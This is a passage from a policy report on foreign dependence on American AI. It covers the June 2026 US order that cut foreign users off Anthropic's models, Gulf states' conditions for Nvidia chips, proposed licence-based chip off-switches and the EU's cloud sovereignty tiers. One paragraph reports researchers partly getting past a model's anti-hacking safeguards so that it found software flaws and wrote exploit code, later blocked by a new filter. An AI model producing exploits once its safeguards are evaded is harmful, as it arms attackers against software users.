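The practical damage was probably small. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but Anthropic had released the model only on June 9, and few hospitals could have come to depend on it in three days. Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Organisations that defend computer networks had more to lose, because Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding software flaws. Some of them still had an earlier version. Outlook Business reports that the American firms Cisco and Dragos could still use Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency could not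 access it despite having an invitation.

### The reason given and what ended it

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The fear had some basis, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners. Anyone who got completely past Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get partly past them, and had used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

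Anthropic tested the technique and found that weaker models, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. If Anthropic is right about Kimi, Chinese spies could gain nothing from the technique that they couldn't already get from a Chinese model. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

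On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all of them American. On June 30, it withdrew the controls on both models. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

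The government had meanwhile put pressure on OpenAI too, asking it to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. In July two members of Congress proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would give orders like the one in June a clearer legal basis. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill does not cover chips.

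### How foreign governments reacted

The European Commission first complained about unequal treatment. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). A few days later he said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." The Commission was then preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals, and had just proposed laws to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

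French president Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting that week's G7 summit, said that France would not buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch" (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026). He called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026) but welcomed the American admission that advanced models could be dangerous. Indian prime minister Narendra Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access.

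Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," but that countries would be doing something wrong if they didn't learn from it and diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, treated the loss as a defence matter, because the best models now help to run drones and protect networks. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, who said that Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it.

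At the summit, several governments talked to Lutnick about a way round the ban. Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, would get access to advanced American models. The list Commerce approved the following week included no foreign organisations.

Customers also objected. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban. By June 19, DW was reporting more than 170 signatories.

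### A hosted model and an owned chip

A customer of a hosted model has no copy to run if the provider cuts off access. If a ministry in Rome had owned 50,000 chips on June 12, it would still have lost Fable 5, because the model never ran on those chips. But the chips would have kept working, and the ministry could have used them to run any model it had a copy of.

Export law also treats model access and chips differently. Commerce regarded access to the models as an export, so it could interrupt a service that people were already using. A chip is exported when the seller ships it. A government that runs chips it already owns in its own data centre is not exporting or transferring anything, so a similar letter to Nvidia would not require that government to stop. Nvidia also has no known way to disable an ordinary chip whose owner refuses updates.

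| What the foreign user has | Whom Washington would have to order | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted American model | The model's provider | The model, within hours |
| Chips rented from an American cloud company | The cloud company | Everything running on them, within hours |
| Its own chips, with no off-switch | The chip company | New chips, updates and support, while installed chips keep running |
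| Its own chips, which need chip licences | The authorizer | Everything running on them, once the current licences expire |

A chip that needed licences to run would be much more like a hosted model, even if the buyer owned it. If a company issued the licences, Commerce could argue that each one sent abroad was an export, much as it did with access to Fable. Commerce would not need that argument if it issued the licences itself. The loss could also be far greater than in June, when customers lost two models and kept the rest. A data centre whose chips stopped would lose every model on them at once, including any backups.

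Foreign customers who rent computing from an American cloud company are already as exposed as users of hosted models were. An order to the operator could cut off many of them, even though the chips are in their own country.

The June order bears more directly on future supplies of chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce already uses is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. The legal doubts about hosted models don't apply to chips, because shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export. Fiona Phillips, a British lawyer quoted by SC Magazine UK, says that chip controls generally set out known restrictions in advance, so companies can plan for them. That is true of the published rules, but after the June order a friendly country could no longer assume that its next shipment was safe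 from a private letter.

*Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (University of Surrey, 2026) describes a paper in which Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski advise Britain to run advanced AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". This would protect against an order like the one in June, provided that Britain had the weights of a good enough model and the local chips didn't have their own off-switch. Woodward and Rogoyski raise a similar problem with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. If Washington persuaded its allies to avoid them, a country's main supply and its backup could both be under American control.

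### Whether the quick reversal shows restraint

The models were unavailable for only 18 days, which some people find reassuring. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that nobody should read the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. Much of the evidence supports him. Commerce had a security reason, even if a poor one, and there is no sign that it demanded anything from the countries that lost access. A week after the order, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a threat (Bloomberg, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026). The case therefore does not show that Washington would disable a friendly country's computers to win a trade dispute.

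But the reversal does not show much concern for allies either. The published conditions for lifting the order were all promises by Anthropic to the US government, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the controls and to change the list of approved users at any time. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

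Part of the pressure to reverse the order probably came from the harm it did in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so American companies lost the models too. An authorizer for AI chips would have a record of which chips it had licensed to which buyer, so it could refuse one country's renewals while American data centres kept running. A chip cut-off might therefore meet less resistance in the United States and last longer.

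Even an 18-day halt in licensing would stop chips that need frequent renewals. With the one-week licences in Petrie's firmware example and no stockpile of licences, each of a country's chips would have been idle for 11 to 18 days, depending on when its licence was last renewed. With one-year licences and renewals spread evenly over the year, only about one chip in 20 would have stopped before the order ended.

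Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, expects the damage to trust to last much longer than the ban. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), he recalls that the Obama administration responded to Snowden with new safeguards and more openness, but European distrust continued. Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation as a warning, because the possibility that the United States might deny others the GPS signal was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo.

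## Gulf states that accept American conditions to get chips

On July 10, 2026, four weeks after ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the US government let some buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import advanced AI chips without an export licence. The UAE had spent more than two years meeting American conditions to gain this access, and Saudi Arabia has met some of the same conditions. Their record is good evidence of how much control a friendly state will give up for chips, but only indirect evidence of whether it would accept an off-switch, because there is no public sign that the US has asked either country to do so.

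### From the first deals to the first chips

The Emirati effort centres on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024, after G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

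The plans grew much larger when Donald Trump visited the region in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 chips.

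For months, hardly any chips followed. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) noted in October that the first approvals had reportedly left out G42, and that the company insisted it could safely own advanced chips as well as house them. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain, allowing each to buy computing power equal to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

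Both companies had wanted far more chips. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years, so the approval covered about 6% of Humain's target. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that each gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, G42's 35,000 would fill about 7% of the first gigawatt of its campus.

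Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. G42's first batch arrived only in May 2026, and Emirati officials have not said how many chips it contained. Just Security attributes the delay to infighting in Washington, where some officials worried about the UAE's ties to China. The Commerce Department also reportedly held back approval until the UAE kept its promises to invest in the United States. If so, Washington was already using the supply of new chips as leverage to get investment as well as security.

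In the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline when Just Security published its account that summer. Gulf governments faced a more immediate danger to their computing from Iranian missiles than from an American off-switch, and the United States was their main protection against such attacks.

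The July rule rewarded the UAE for its support. The rule's text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sorts Emirati buyers into groups:

| Buyer in the UAE | Needs an export licence for advanced chips? | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No end date |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI | No | No end date |
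| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Other companies | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

To stay on the list after April 6, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. Registering a new company in Delaware might be enough, or American investors might have to own most of G42. In September, TNW cited a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment.

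Just Security describes G42's access as "near-unfettered", which is accurate about quantity but overlooks the deadline. The deadline applies only to exports and transfers, so G42's installed chips would keep running if it passed without a deal.

Saudi Arabia did not receive this upgrade, so Humain still needs export licences. Morgan Lewis expects the rule for the UAE to become the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf states.

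### What is public about the conditions

Neither the U.S. government nor the companies have published the conditions attached to the November 2025 approvals. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions only "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and continuing checks by BIS. People familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions to Bloomberg (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*). The Middle East Institute urged the department to publish the conditions so that other buyers would know what to expect. Nothing public suggests that the unpublished terms include an off-switch, though they could.

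A month before the approvals, Chavez expected the export licences to forbid Chinese technology and personnel and to require the companies to keep logs, submit to audits and let American inspectors in. G42's description of its "Regulated Technology Environment" fits this fairly well. The company says it screens staff, restricts access to the chips, monitors them continuously and keeps them separate from its other systems. The State Department said in spring 2026 that this environment was already operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

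More is known about G42's 2024 deal with Microsoft. Despite its name, the deal's Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between the two companies, though both governments helped shape it. G42 agreed to verify its customers' identities and exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. G42 would then get a hearing before neutral arbitrators, which none of the chip licence designs described earlier offers a buyer.

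In February 2026 G42 volunteered for closer monitoring, announcing a "Common Operating Picture" that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. It also planned to track work on the chips down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This goes well beyond location reporting and the power and usage readings that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects. An American official might learn which organisations were using an Emirati data centre and how heavily, though G42 has not said whether anyone outside the company could see the content of their work.

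It is unclear how much of this system exists. G42 announced an intention, the State Department said in the spring that the company and its American partners were "exploring" it, and the UAE's embassy in Washington now describes a pilot. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress G42 was acting "on a voluntary basis" and that the system could be a model for others. No rule required it, but G42 was still waiting for its first chips and had good reason to please the people who would decide whether it got more.

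G42's announcement doesn't mention any American power to disable the chips. If the system revealed a forbidden Chinese customer to American officials, G42's own staff would have to cut the customer off. If they refused, Washington could stop sending new chips or penalize the company.

The formal conditions may now be looser than they were in 2025. Just Security notes that chips imported without an export licence no longer carry licence conditions, such as limits on remote use by Chinese companies. A later rule on remote access may have closed part of that gap, since the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule brings controls on remote use closer to those on shipments. Core42 also rents out computing power, so Nvidia's new location requirement for foreign cloud companies presumably applies to it.

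### American operators inside Gulf data centres

A ministry in Abu Dhabi that rents computing from Microsoft can use the chips only through Microsoft's software, which checks the ministry's account, picks a server and starts a virtual machine on it. Microsoft can stop the ministry's work by suspending the account, shutting down the virtual machine or turning off the server over the network. Each takes minutes and needs no special feature in the chip. Microsoft can also cut off one customer without interrupting others.

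In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using the company's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft made this decision itself, based on its terms of service. There is no public report of an American company doing the same to a Gulf government, but Washington could order one to.

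G42 owns the data centres where Microsoft runs this service. It could cut off the electricity or lock the engineers out, but neither would keep an Emirati ministry's work running, because Microsoft controls the computing. The work depends on both companies, and either one can stop it.

Chavez warns Washington that a host state's sovereignty over physical assets may eventually override American influence. The Emirati government could take the drastic step of seizing the servers, erasing them and installing its own software, and ordinary chips would then work for it. It would lose Microsoft's software and any data it couldn't decrypt, services might be down for weeks, and it could expect no more American chips. But if the chips needed licences to run, it would gain nothing by seizing them. An off-switch would therefore let Washington keep control over the chips even after American operators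 had lost the building.

American companies do not run every project in the Gulf. The arrangements below are those Chavez described in October 2025, some of them still only planned:

| Project | Owner of the data centre | Who runs the computing | Could an American operator stop a customer's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud at G42 sites | G42 | Microsoft | Yes |
| Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies | Yes |
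| Amazon's AI Zone with Humain | Not public | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain runs its own models on it | Yes |
| G42's own systems | G42 | G42 | No |
| Humain's "AI factories" with Nvidia chips | Humain | Humain | No |

Under the preliminary Emirati agreement, American companies would get 400,000 of every 500,000 chips and G42 would get the other 100,000. If that split held, the US government could stop 80% of the UAE's new AI computing by ordering a few companies to shut it down, even if none of the chips had an off-switch. Much of that capacity would probably serve customers in other countries, so the effect on Emirati public services would depend on where the Emirati government ran its own work.

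Stopping the chips that G42 or Humain runs would be much harder, because the companies' own engineers have the passwords. Saudi officials call the Humain chips a sovereign asset for training national AI models. The chips already installed are sovereign in the sense used in this report.

Chavez regards this arrangement as riskier for the United States than the others. Export licences give officials little continuing control over how a site operates, and revoking one is a costly step that comes after the damage is done. Microsoft has continuing control at G42, and an official who shared Chavez's concern might see an off-switch as a way to get it at sites that no American company runs. Humain would then lose the control that distinguishes its own data centres from rented ones.

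### What Gulf officials have said

Emirati officials speak enthusiastically about American oversight. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba says on the UAE Embassy's web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*: "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." The embassy also promises there that American partners will have real-time visibility of the chips. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, says in G42's announcement that trust and verification must be "engineered directly into the compute layer". He also spoke of a "trusted control regime" at an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*.

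None of these statements mentions an off-switch or remote shutdown. The phrase "engineered directly into the compute layer" could describe a lock as well as a tracker, but G42 lists only checking and recording under that heading.

Emirati officials also avoided the subject when they had an obvious chance to raise it. On July 1, 2026, the day Anthropic's models became available again, Jawaher Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, published a post titled *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*. Almheiri writes that the UAE is "all in on the United States" and mentions its investment in Anthropic, but does not mention the order that had just cut off Emirati users along with everyone else.

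These diplomats and executives are addressing an American audience while they wait for more chips, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think in private. Some Gulf investments are also at odds with the ambassador's account. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has increased its investment in a data centre near Paris that will serve the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Just Security interprets both as a sign that the investors want options outside the American and Chinese systems.

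### Whether a Gulf state would accept an off-switch

The UAE has made several concessions to get American chips. It gave up Huawei equipment, let Microsoft run a cloud inside its data centres and offered to show American officials how its chips are used. Its leading AI company is reportedly considering American owners. TNW argues that each concession has secured only temporary permission, which would put the UAE under constant pressure to offer another.

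American ownership could even make an off-switch unnecessary. A majority American-owned G42 would probably have to obey an order from Washington to stop serving a customer, as Microsoft would, even if the customer was using chips that G42 owned. But its staff in Abu Dhabi would also have to obey Emirati law, so the outcome of a serious dispute would be less certain than with a chip whose licence had run out.

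The UAE has accepted this kind of dependency before. The embassy's page cites the 2009 agreement that gave the country access to American civilian nuclear technology. In return, the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, so it has to import reactor fuel. But a fuelled reactor runs for more than a year, and the UAE can buy fuel from several countries. A chip that needed a new licence every week would stop much sooner, and only the authorizer could supply the licence.

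Most of the Gulf's concessions on chips that it owns concern who may buy, use and monitor them. If Washington became unhappy, it could refuse the next shipment. Neither government is known to have agreed to let Washington disable chips it already has, and both have kept some computing that no American company runs. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces import advanced chips indefinitely, without an export licence and with no published requirement for an off-switch. That rule would have been an obvious place to require a remote lock if Washington had considered one essential for trusting the UAE.

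The American-operated data centres weaken this second argument, because their Gulf customers already depend on a company that can stop their work at any time. These customers have accepted that risk for rented computing, where the chips usually belong to someone else. A Gulf state would therefore probably accept an off-switch most readily on chips in the big commercial campuses, where an American operator could already cut off its access. It would have more reason to refuse one on the chips that run its ministries and armed forces.

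The potential harm from a shutdown is also growing. Almheiri says the UAE's president wants half of all federal government operations to run within two years on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If the government meets this target, a shutdown in 2028 would harm it much more than one in 2024, when it made its first concessions.

The Gulf states also have some leverage. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Chavez warns that Gulf money could make American AI companies dependent on Emirati and Saudi priorities. An administration that demanded an off-switch would risk part of that investment. It might also be reluctant to offend a partner in the war with Iran, although a later administration could see the relationship differently. Democrats in Congress have already questioned the chip approvals because a company linked to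 Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency business. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the purchase and the approvals were connected, and there has been no formal finding of wrongdoing.

The US government will have an opportunity to ask for more conditions when G42's permission expires in April 2027. If G42 has not become American by then and BIS turns down its application, the company will need ordinary export licences again, and BIS could attach conditions to them as it did in 2025. G42 could refuse an off-switch and keep using its installed chips. But only 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, a tenth of its planned size, was due to be running by the end of 2026, so if G42 refused, it might not get the chips for most of the rest.

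## European clouds and the aim that nobody holds a kill switch

The Gulf states dealt with their dependence on American technology by offering Washington more oversight, while the European Union is trying to become less dependent. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed rules meant to stop foreign governments from switching off the cloud services that European public authorities use. The rules cover in detail who owns and runs a cloud, but leave out its hardware. If anyone sold chips that someone in America could disable, a European cloud could run on them and still earn a high sovereignty rating.

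### The F-35 dispute

Europe's argument about kill switches began over American fighter jets. In early March 2025, the Trump administration paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Forbes reported that the pause also stopped American help updating the radar jammers on Ukraine's F-16s. Countries that had bought the F-35, a newer American fighter, began to ask whether Washington could ground their aircraft.

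Joachim Schranzhofer, communications chief of the German defence company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the F-35 was "more than just a rumour". He offered no evidence, and Hensoldt makes radar for the Eurofighter, a rival jet. But General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its jets from outside. On March 18 the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme stated, "There is no kill switch."

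Nobody has shown that the denials were false, but they did not settle the matter, because an F-35 needs constant support from the United States. Before a flight, the crew loads data files that help the aircraft recognize enemy radars and missiles. Foreign air forces prepare most of these files in laboratories at an American base in Florida, and the files go out of date as opponents change their equipment. Spare parts come from a worldwide pool that the Pentagon owns. If the United States withdrew this support, an air force could keep flying for a while, but its jets would become easier to shoot down and more of them would be grounded each month.

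Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, wrote that he did not know whether the F-35 had a kill switch, but that the United States could disable the jets by withholding spare parts. Jarlov had helped choose the F-35 for Denmark and now regretted it, because Trump wanted to take Greenland, a Danish territory. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, also worried about maintenance and components, and Canada's new government ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s.

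Yet Belgium decided in the summer of 2025 to buy 11 more F-35s, and Denmark announced that October that it would buy 16 more. Both governments evidently thought the alternatives were worse. Buyers of AI chips have even fewer alternatives, so Europeans might still buy chips with a kill switch even if they were angry about it.

An ordinary AI chip has few parts that wear out and can run for years without updates, so it depends on its maker much less than an F-35 does. A chip that needed a new licence every week would depend on its maker more than an F-35 does.

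### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American companies generally may not provide services to people under US sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

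Many European politicians and journalists accepted that account, and Fortune (2026) still gives it. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said that Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Microsoft agrees that Khan lost his account but denies cutting off the ICC as an institution. Its statement leaves open whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account.

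An American order named one person in The Hague, and that person lost access to an American email service. This required no special mechanism, because any email provider can close an account. Who cut off access matters for judging Microsoft, but much less for judging Europe's exposure. The sanctions also cut ICC officials off from Visa, Mastercard, Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026). In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

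The case is good evidence that Washington will disrupt a service in a friendly country to punish an individual, but weaker evidence that it would shut down a whole country's computing. Resilience Media quotes an analyst, Meyers, who doubts that anyone would use a "full-on kill switch", because American providers would lobby hard against it, but who expects small, targeted actions to continue. An authorizer for AI chips could also act on a small scale, by refusing licences to a single data centre.

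### How the fear became a proposal

Propp recalls that France had asked for European alternatives to American clouds for more than five years, but Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and other free-trading countries resisted. By 2026 most of them had changed their minds. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that Europe lacked an innovative technology sector. Propp thinks the ICC sanctions and Trump's designs on Greenland then did much to convince Europeans that they could not rely on American cloud companies.

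The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) announced the European Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3. The package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, along with an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology in energy. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told CNBC, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," according to The Next Web's *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch*. Nine days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, which illustrated her concern.

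Virkkunen's words are broad enough to include chips, but the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is mostly about cloud companies. Its opening memorandum reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The memorandum warns that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors", meaning those from outside the EU, could disrupt services.

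In prepared remarks, Virkkunen said that Europe wanted to avoid depending on "single dominant suppliers, especially from non-like-minded countries" (Virkkunen and Jørgensen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*). Nvidia is the dominant supplier of AI chips, although its home country, the United States, is generally considered like-minded.

### What each tier covers

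The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. Each EU country would have a year to work out which of its public activities matter for public order, and which of the top three levels each needs. Defence would need the highest level. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. A cloud company could declare that it meets level 1, but would need an independent audit for the other levels, with a review every year.

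The criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) cover software but put hardware "outside of the scope". A chip's firmware probably counts as software, because the annexes take their definitions from an earlier EU law that treats any computer code as software. The list of evidence for auditors supports this, since it includes the operator's procedures for firmware updates. The rules could therefore cover an off-switch in firmware, but would not cover one in the chip's circuits. The table applies this to each level and gives the Commission's estimates, as Propp reports them, of how many public contracts would need that level.

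| Level | Share of public contracts | What the cloud operator must mainly show | Off-switch in firmware | Off-switch in circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 70% | It has a legal base in the EU and keeps its servers and data there | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 | About 20% | Foreign owners can't disrupt the service, and the operator blocks remote features in foreign software | Probably covered | Not covered |
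| 3 | Under 10% | No foreign country or company controls the operator, and its staff are EU citizens | Probably covered | Not covered |
| 4 | About 1% | Nobody outside the EU controls its software either | Covered | Not covered |

Level 1 is mainly about location. Microsoft's European subsidiaries already keep customers' data in Europe and could probably meet most of its requirements. The rule that servers must be in the EU covers only where the chips are, so a data centre in Dublin could qualify even if its chips needed weekly licences from Washington.

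Level 2 seems designed for cases like the ICC's. A foreign-controlled provider would have to show that it had prevented any foreign government or company from disrupting its service. It would also have to show that its owners couldn't make it apply foreign sanctions, unless those sanctions were legitimate under European law. An American company probably couldn't promise this on its own, since its managers have to obey American law. A European operator would probably have to run the service separately.

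The same level has strict rules on foreign software, even for European-owned clouds. An operator would have to block "any remote features that could materially tamper with or disrupt a device", including features that arrive in updates. Blocking would work against a stop command, but not against a licence that the chip must receive to keep working. To comply, the operator would realistically have to refuse any firmware that needed licences.

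Level 2 would also require source-code audits of security-relevant foreign software, with full access for an independent auditor. If this included the firmware on Nvidia's chips, most of which is closed, European auditors could read code that might contain a hidden lock. If Nvidia refused, an operator would need a different chip or an exception, so the rule would put some commercial pressure on Nvidia to agree.

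Level 3 keeps these software rules and adds the ban on foreign control of the operator. The Commission could make an exception for companies from an "associated" country that met six conditions. One is that the country has no power to compel a cloud provider to disrupt its service or enforce foreign sanctions. Propp thinks this condition could exclude the United States. The ICC sanctions and the Anthropic order would make it hard for the Commission to find that the United States meets it.

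Level 4 has the strictest software requirement. The operator would have to show that no foreign country or company has effective control over the design, development or maintenance of its software components. Nvidia controls the driver and firmware that its chips need, so on a literal reading no cloud that used Nvidia chips could reach level 4, even if the chips had no off-switch. Intel and AMD processors also run on their makers' firmware. Auditors may well interpret the rule more loosely, because otherwise hardly any modern data centre would pass.

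The proposed criteria for level 4 require control of the software supply chain only. A level 4 cloud could run on foreign chips if Europeans controlled all the code on them, and auditors would not have to look for a kill switch in the circuits. Some descriptions make level 4 sound stricter on chips than this. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, for example, refers to "full supply-chain transparency and control".

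### A European gigafactory with American chips

The EU plans to support "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each for training advanced models. Suppose a European company builds one near Barcelona, staffs it with EU citizens and fills it with Nvidia chips. The company rents some of the capacity to the Spanish government and applies for level 3.

A level 3 rating would be worth having with the chips that Nvidia sells today. Washington could not order a cloud company with that rating to cut off a Spanish ministry, although it could order Microsoft to do so. The company's installed chips would also keep running as long as it controlled its own updates.

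Suppose that the company's next 50,000 chips have Petrie's security blocks built into their circuits, and that each chip licence lasts three days. The company's ownership, staff and location have not changed. Because the circuits are hardware, the auditors could leave them out of their assessment and renew the rating. If the authorizer then stopped issuing licences, half the site would be idle within three days, and the ministry would have no warning from the site's certificate.

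A determined auditor might object that a company issuing licences under a contract with the site could count as a subcontractor, which level 2 would require to have its staff and equipment in the EU. But Nvidia could presumably meet that rule by opening a licensing office in Munich, which would still belong to an American company. Level 3 bans foreign-controlled subcontractors only if they might need access to classified or sensitive information, and a licence issuer would not need such access to sign random numbers. If the Commerce Department issued the licences itself, it might have no contract with the site.

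The proposal could treat an American-owned cloud more strictly than the Spanish one. At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider, such as a Microsoft subsidiary, would have to show that no foreign government could disrupt its service. An auditor might reasonably ask how it could promise this if its chips depended on US government licences, although Microsoft could point to the exclusion of hardware. The requirement would not apply to a European-owned provider with identical chips.

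The levels also apply only when a public body buys cloud services. A defence ministry that bought its own chips and ran them in its own building would be best protected against an order to a cloud company, but the Act would not require it to check the chips for a kill switch. The rules would not cover most private companies either. A power grid operator could voluntarily carry out a similar risk assessment, and the Commission could later make such assessments compulsory in critical industries.

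### What the package does about chips

Elsewhere in the package, the Commission treats dependence on foreign chips as a problem for industrial policy. The Act would require public authorities buying innovative cloud or AI services to give some credit for hardware designed or made in the EU. But the credit must be "ancillary and not decisive", so a bidder with Nvidia chips could lose a few points and still win. Using European chips would also make it easier for a data centre to qualify as a "strategic project".

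The second Chips Act is meant to increase the supply. The Next Web reports that the Commission wants to attract €120 billion of investment by 2035, and that officials are discussing a €30 billion factory for very advanced chips. The first Chips Act aimed to give the EU 20% of the world market by 2030, a target that most analysts now think cannot be reached.

Making chips in a European factory would not remove an off-switch built into an American design. Petrie's blocks would be part of the design, so a factory in Dresden would reproduce them just as one in Taiwan would. To avoid a switch, Europe needs either its own designs or an American design that its experts can inspect.

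For an earlier purchase of cloud services, the Commission judged sovereignty with a scoring system that examined the origin of hardware, including the graphics chips used for AI, as heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* describes. Its officials therefore knew how to assess hardware. They may have left it out of the new levels because a legally binding rule on the origin of chips would have disqualified almost every cloud in Europe.

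### Objections from America and from Europe

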